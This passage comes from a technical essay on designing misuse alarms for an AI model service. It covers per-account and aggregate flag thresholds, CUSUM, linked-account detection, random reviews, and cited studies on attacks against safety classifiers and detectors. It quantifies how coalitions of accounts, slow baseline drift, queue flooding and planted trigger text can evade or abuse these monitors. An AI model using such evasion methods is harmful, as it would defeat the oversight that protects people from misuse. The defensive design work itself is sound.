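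A monitor is useful even if it blocks the adversary's requests only moderately more often than matching honest ones. If it blocked them five times as often, the adversary's success rate in the balanced example, with 1% of honest requests blocked, would fall from 96% to about 80%. To stop every attack while still blocking only 1% of honest requests, it would have to block the adversary's requests about 25 times as often. Operators can therefore still expect clustering to catch campaigns with unusual goals or reused prompts, but not those made up entirely of common requests.

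Sun, Zhao and colleagues discarded nearly half of the candidate synthetic tasks because the separate answers failed their tests or did not work together, so the success rates apply only to tasks that divide cleanly into pieces. Nobody knows what share of dangerous projects do. The tasks were also all about computer security, where a program can check whether the combined answers work. In other fields, such as laboratory biology, much of the difficulty may lie in work that no set of answers can replace.

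### What escapes the limit

A service can do better if it obtains information that the requests don't contain, or if it restricts what people can do with the answers. The most direct way is to link accounts reliably, since the reference monitor with access to who shared the answers made no mistakes. Partial linkage can also be effective. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method identified 96 to 100% of all the campaign's accounts from the similarity of their queries, but the test assumed a known campaign size and used thresholds chosen with hindsight.

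Identity checks link accounts more strongly than payment or network records do. According to the Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for a physical government-issued photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, but only for a few uses. A personhood credential is less intrusive because it lets users prove they are real people without revealing anything else. *Personhood credentials* (2024) discusses how governments or other trusted institutions could issue them. Friedman and Resnick had earlier proposed a similar device, a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once for a given community. Neither would stop an adversary who pays other people to lend their identities.

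Making new accounts harder to get weakens the assumption that an adversary can always get another one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which introduced the per-user buffer of suspicious prompts, suggests stronger identity or payment checks for this reason. But the effect may be small for short tasks. In one set of runs without any defence, the adversary needed about 3.5 accounts per task on average, which would cost about $70 at a hypothetical $20 per account. The same fee would add $500,000 to the cost of a campaign with 25,000 accounts. Friedman and Resnick point out that entry fees let a community trust its newcomers, but exclude people for whom membership is worth less than the fee.

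Scoped authorization gives only approved customers access to sensitive functionality, and only for a defined purpose. OpenAI does this for computer security with its Daybreak programme. Approved organisations get fewer refusals, but must use the workspace and project named in the approval and may not resell access or pass it on to their own customers. In the model, authorization moves honest customers into recognisable, established groups, where protection requires little sacrifice. It works against divided tasks only if the service also withholds some of the necessary pieces from everyone else, so honest people without approval lose access to them.

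Delayed verification means waiting for more evidence before making a final decision. For example, a service could hold back a sensitive answer until a reviewer has confirmed the customer's project. The delay helps only if the service gets evidence from outside the conversation, because more requests of the same kind leave the two worlds just as hard to tell apart.

A service can also gather new evidence by experiment. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at randomly chosen times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also falsely flagged an honest team with a backup arrangement in 82 to 98% of cases. With twelve weekly periods, the test takes about three months, and it slows service for honest customers in the group.

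Finally, the service can control how people use the answers. If code the model writes runs only in the service's sandbox, an isolated environment, the service can see which programs the customer combines and can block dangerous actions. It loses that control as soon as the customer can copy the code and run it elsewhere.

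## Designing a misuse alarm against noise and spreading

An operator with only one alarm has to decide what to miss. A capped total ignores broken scripts but can hide busy accounts, and a per-source alarm finds busy accounts but never notices quiet ones. Since all these tests use the same daily flag counts, they cost little to run, and a service like the one in the running example can run four of them side by side:

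- A per-source alarm fires when one account reaches a set number of flags in a day. It deals with concentrated misuse, which allows the operator to limit each account's influence elsewhere.
- A capped total covers the whole service and detects broad shifts. The operator compares it with a daily threshold and also feeds it into a CUSUM, which finds smaller rises that last.
- A pooled search counts the accounts with at least two flags and those with at least three. This simplified form of higher criticism finds coalitions that are too small to move the total much.
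- Group totals add up the flags of linked accounts without a cap, while the capped total and the pooled search count each linked group as one account.

All four need the classifier to flag something, so an operator who also wants to catch tasks split into ordinary-looking requests has to add a stateful monitor.

### Setting the numbers

The operator starts by deciding how many noisy accounts the alarm must tolerate. If, for example, past records show that up to ten accounts have malfunctioned on the same day, the alarm should stay quiet when ten do. If one faulty software release could break hundreds of customers' scripts at once, treating those customers as a linked group is better than raising the tolerance to hundreds.

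The level of the per-source alarm depends on how much honest accounts differ. The table shows the average time between false alarms across all 10,000 accounts. The middle column uses the usual Poisson assumption. In the last column, the accounts' average rates follow an exponential distribution with the same overall mean of 0.1 flags a day.

| Flags that trigger the alarm | Identical accounts | Uneven accounts |
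|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 days | 1.5 days |
| 5 | 3.6 years | 16 days |
| 6 | 215 years | 6 months |

A level of 6 is tolerable in both cases, so the cap should be 5, just below it. By the hidden-amount rule, a coalition can hide more than the margin only if there is a gap between the cap and the tolerable level. A higher cap would only let broken scripts add more to the total.

Next, the operator estimates the normal level from the median of past daily totals, as in the training example, and measures the spread in a similarly robust way after subtracting predictable swings such as weekends. If $\mu$ is the normal level, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, $k$ the number of noisy accounts to tolerate and $c$ the cap, the threshold is

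$$T = \mu + kc + z\sigma,$$

where $z$ sets the allowance for chance. In the example, $\mu$ is 1,000 and $kc$ is 50. The old threshold of 1,158 leaves 108 flags for chance, or about 3.4 standard deviations, so it can stay. On a day when ten accounts reach the cap, the alarm fires with a probability of about 1 in 3,000. This is a stricter meaning of tolerance than $M/c$, which would give 31 accounts here but would let the alarm fire on almost half of such days.

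The last step is to set a yearly limit on false alarms and divide it among the tests. This works whether or not the tests are independent, because their combined false alarm rate is at most the sum of their individual rates. Suppose the limit is three a year. It makes sense to give most of it to the per-source alarm, because a reviewer can check one account quickly, while an alarm about the whole service may take days to explain. At a level of 6, the per-source alarm uses about two a year if accounts are uneven. The pooled search could fire when 80 accounts have two or more flags or 18 have three or more. With identical accounts, this would give a false alarm less than once in two years, even if ten accounts were noisy every day. The daily total and the group totals use very little of what remains.

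These thresholds depend on an accurate model of normal behaviour. With uneven accounts, about 83 would have two or more flags on a normal day, and the pooled search would fire on most days. Bridges and colleagues treat alerts that keep exceeding the budget as a sign that the model doesn't fit. In their test, the target was at most one alert a minute. Customary cutoffs that flag the rarest 2% or 0.3% of events gave about 50 and 14 alerts a minute, while the cutoff they calculated from the budget gave 0.64.

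### Four cases

The table applies the design to four situations. The 50 busy accounts have no known links. The 2,000 quiet accounts each add one extra flag every 20 days, or 100 a day in total. In the deliberate false alarm, one person uses 50 linked accounts to send harmless requests that the classifier is known to flag.

| Situation | Per-source alarm | Capped total | Pooled search | Group totals |
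|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broken script, 500 flags | fires | silent, rises by 5 | silent | no group |
| 50 busy accounts, 5 flags each | silent | fires at about 1,245 | fires, with about 52 accounts at three or more | no group |
| 2,000 quiet accounts | silent | CUSUM fires after about 4 days | silent | silent unless most are linked |
| Deliberate false alarm, 50 linked accounts, 5 flags each | silent | silent, hardly changes | silent | fires at 250 |

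The busy accounts and the staged alarm produce identical scores, so the staged alarm would have set off both service-wide tests if the operator hadn't found the links.

Some misuse still escapes detection. On a single day, a coalition of unlinked accounts can add up to about 158 flags before the average total reaches the threshold, compared with 468 under the earlier settings. The CUSUM makes it much harder for a coalition to stay hidden over many days, but one that adds only 25 flags a day could still go undetected for months.

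### Staged responses

Uncapped evidence should be enough to start a review. If a single account has 500 flags, or a linked group has 250, somebody should look at it soon. A mistaken review wastes some staff time and causes some loss of privacy. Automatic blocking can do much more damage, and anyone who can produce flags can try to trigger it. It should therefore require capped evidence from several independent actors, with each linked group counted as one.

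For example, the service might automatically refuse all requests that closely resemble a new attack prompt only after ten separate actors have used it. One person with 50 linked accounts couldn't trigger that rule. Under the same principle, the more than 60 accounts at Belo would have counted as one actor, so their signals alone could not have led to an automatic suspension. Between review and blocking, the operator can use measures that are easy to reverse, such as slower service or an extra check on new accounts.

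Reviewing an alarm adds delay. If a review takes four hours, the 50 busy accounts send about 40 more flagged requests in the meantime. The delay is less serious because the classifier can still refuse a dangerous request when it arrives. It can do this without evidence from other accounts, as long as the refusal does not also penalise the account.

Network engineers have long used this approach, combining evidence that takes few resources to gather with evidence that takes many. In *LADS*, Sekar, Duffield and colleagues (2006) describe a two-stage system for detecting floods, which are attacks that overwhelm a customer's internet connection with traffic. They ran it offline on eleven days of real traffic from a large internet provider, covering more than 22,000 customer connections.

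The first stage of LADS only counts packets. Every five minutes it compares each connection's count with the average for the same time of the week over the previous five weeks, and it raises an alarm if the count is at least five standard deviations above that average. The second stage then fetches detailed traffic records for that connection and looks for addresses that receive too much traffic, or too much of a suspicious type. The first stage should be more sensitive than the second, because a false alarm there only wastes some computing, while an attack it misses never reaches the second stage.

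The trigger reduced the detailed data that needed analysis by 80% and still matched 85% of the alarms from the provider's existing commercial system. The two stages together reported about 15 incidents an hour, which Sekar and colleagues thought the provider's security staff could easily handle. Nobody could say how many of these were real attacks. Processing five minutes of data took less than five minutes on old hardware, so the system could have kept up with live traffic.

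Sekar and colleagues report that LADS missed only 1 of 80 commercial alarms, but this leaves out seven others that the trigger missed. Those were fairly small attacks that did not overload the very large connections they targeted. With them included, LADS missed 8 of 86 alarms, or about 9%. Even that may be too low, since an 85% match would mean that the trigger alone missed about 13. Leaving out small attacks is reasonable for floods, where they do little harm, but it would be much less reasonable for misuse of an AI model, where an adversary may need only a few answers.

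In the running example, a language model could first read the requests of every account with three or more flags. It would check one or two honest accounts a day if accounts are identical and seven or eight if they are uneven. Human reviewers would then see only the cases the model could not explain.

### Deliberate false alarms

Flags do not always reflect the account owner's intent. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that an attacker who inserts a short text into a victim's prompt template can make a safety classifier reject the victim's harmless requests. When the attacker knew the inner workings of Llama Guard 3, about 30 characters were enough to block more than 97% of these requests. Without that knowledge, the attacker could block at most about 87% with Llama Guard 3 and less than 16% with GPT-4o.

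The two existing defences that Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried weakened the attack but did more harm than good, because the classifiers then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe prompts and flagged more than 10% of safe ones. Adding a second classifier of a different kind looks more promising for an aggregate alarm. Attack text designed for Llama Guard 3 also worked 66% of the time on its close relative Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7% of the time on GPT-4o. An operator could therefore require two unrelated classifiers to agree before any automatic penalty. This would miss more misuse, since two classifiers that each catch 90% of it independently will both flag only 81%. Reviews can still start when either one flags something.

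An adversary can also overload the monitor. A safety check that runs out of time must either let requests through unchecked or refuse legitimate ones, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Shield to Target*.

Human reviewers are even easier to overload. Tedesco and Aickelin (2013), in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, list three effects of a flood of false alerts: storage fills up, the sensor loses alerts or stops working, and the analyst can no longer find the real attacks. Their defence in effect caps each type of alert at one a second, with unused allowance saved up for bursts of up to ten. On a recorded 80-second flood, this cut the number of alerts from 300,299 to 109.

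Dropping alerts destroys evidence, so Tedesco and Aickelin also suggest recording repeats as one alert with a count. But the count may hide a real attack of the same type. A misuse alarm can reduce this risk by limiting each linked group's share of the review queue. If reviewers can handle 40 cases a day and no group may take more than two places, an adversary needs 20 actors that appear unconnected to fill the queue. Reviewers should still see each group's full total, or the limit will hide a large coalition.

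Bridges and colleagues also note that when an alarm adjusts its own threshold to stay within its alert budget, an adversary can flood it with events during an attack, making the threshold so strict that the attack no longer triggers an alert. They recommend a separate detector that monitors the rate of events and would detect the flood.

Finally, an adversary can corrupt the estimate of normal behaviour. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, found that attackers could substantially improve their chances of evading a detector on a large network by manipulating its training data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far this can go for a simple detector that averages recent data and flags anything more than a distance $r$ from the average. If the adversary supplies a share $\nu$ of the training data, the average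 moves by at most

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

in expectation, however long the attack lasts. This is the same expression as for colluders under centered clipping. With 5% of the data, the shift stays below 5.3% of $r$. Without a limit on the adversary's share, the average keeps moving in proportion to the amount of data it sends. In tests on real web traffic with no such limit, adversaries had to send at most 35% as many examples as the original training set contained before their attacks passed as normal. Capping each actor's share of the training data is therefore as important as capping its share of the alarm.

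Kloft and Laskov analyse a second safeguard. If false alarms exceed a set rate, the operator restores a safe earlier version of the baseline and stops updating it for a while. The baseline then goes out of date, and an adversary who can cause false alarms can keep updates from resuming.

A patient adversary may never cause a burst of false alarms. Suppose the operator of the imaginary service estimates the normal level as the median of the last 60 days, and a coalition raises its daily number of flags by one every two days. The median lags by about a month, so the total stays only about 15 flags above it. Neither the daily threshold nor the CUSUM is likely to fire, yet after a year the coalition produces about 180 flags a day. Comparing the current level with a checked period from a year earlier would reveal the 18% rise. But honest traffic also changes over a year, so somebody has to explain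 every lasting change.

### Testing the design

The main result of a test should be the miss rate for different coalition sizes and different amounts of activity per account. A single overall detection rate mostly reflects which coalitions the tester happened to choose. For the running example, the daily threshold, the pooled search and the per-source alarm together should detect unlinked coalitions on a single day with about these probabilities:

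| Accounts in the coalition | 1 flag each | 2 flags each | 5 flags each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 3% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 200 | 75% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

These are predictions under the Poisson assumption. To measure the real probabilities, the operator can insert artificial coalitions into recorded traffic. Sekar and colleagues did this kind of test on their trigger. They added 20 artificial surges of a given size at random times to the record of every connection and measured how many the trigger missed at each threshold. A second table should show how many days the CUSUM takes to detect the coalitions that the daily tests miss.

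The background traffic should be real, with resellers, shared software and broken scripts left in. It should also contain honest groups that look like coalitions, such as professional security testers or a customer who runs a standard set of questions through many accounts. Misuse should be about as rare as it is in practice. Because recorded traffic may contain unnoticed coalitions, reviewers should inspect an unexpected alarm before counting it as false.

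False alarms are easiest to interpret as a rate per source per day. The 15 incidents an hour from LADS amount to only one per connection every two months. The running example's budget of three false alarms a year comes to less than one per million accounts per day. The operator should also report the daily total, which determines how many reviewers the operator needs.

Confirming such low rates takes a long time. If a test covers $n$ independent days without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ a day, with 95% confidence. After a year without a false alarm, the operator can conclude only that there are probably fewer than three a year. Simulating more days from the same data can help, but only if the simulation reproduces the variation that all accounts share.

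The test should also include people who know the design and try to defeat it. Besides hiding misuse, they should try to provoke an automatic block, fill the review queue and shift the baseline. Testers should measure each attempt by the accounts, money or time it takes, since a determined adversary with enough resources can probably do all of these things.

### Secret and random thresholds

Every figure so far assumes that the adversary knows the thresholds. Operators often keep them secret, as Facebook did with SynchroTrap's similarity threshold. Secrecy probably stops careless adversaries, but it is a poor basis for a design. Kloft and Laskov follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows how it works. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) likewise chooses its thresholds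 assuming that the attacker can calculate them. An adversary with many disposable accounts can also find a fixed threshold by experimenting and seeing which accounts survive.

Randomization can help even if the adversary knows the rules. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, consider a password guesser who must decide how many passwords to try per second. A fixed threshold lets the guesser work safely just below it. If the defender draws the threshold at random, faster guessing always carries a higher risk, so a rational attacker slows down or gives up. Suppose an attack gains $g$ if it goes undetected and costs the attacker $p$ if it doesn't. It is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches

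$$\frac{g}{g+p}.$$

In the running example, if an account is worth 20 flags to the adversary and a review always exposes a hostile account, the operator should review accounts with five flags 20% of the time (5/25) and accounts with three flags 13% of the time. Applying this rule to every account with at least three flags would cause an unnecessary review about once every five days, or once a day if accounts are uneven. Extending it to accounts with one or two flags would mean reviewing about 47 innocent accounts a day, which is probably too many.

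Random reviews help most against small coalitions. In the earlier table, ten accounts with five flags each have only about a 0.1% chance of being detected on a given day. Random reviews have an 89% chance of including at least one of these accounts, and a reviewer who recognises one hostile account can look for the others.

The adversary must not learn the result of the draw before acting. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that if the adversary does learn it, a random choice among configurations does no better on average than the best fixed one. The operator should therefore draw again every day, since a threshold drawn once and kept for a year is effectively fixed, and the adversary may discover it.

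*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) raises two objections to random decisions, using examples such as university admissions. First, the law may require identical cases to have identical outcomes. Second, once randomization has persuaded people to stop gaming the system, the decision-maker has a reason to go back to a fixed rule because it gives more accurate results, but doing so brings the gaming back.

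The fairness objection is strong against random suspensions but much weaker against random reviews, because two accounts with the same flags would still face the same standard once someone reads their requests. Reviews do intrude on privacy, which is another reason to start them at three flags. The second objection applies fully to random reviews. If they deter small coalitions, reviewers will find almost nothing, and someone will eventually propose cancelling the reviews to save money. Braverman and Garg prove their result for a decision-maker who cannot commit to the published policy, so the operator should commit in advance, for instance by having an outside auditor check that the draws still happen.
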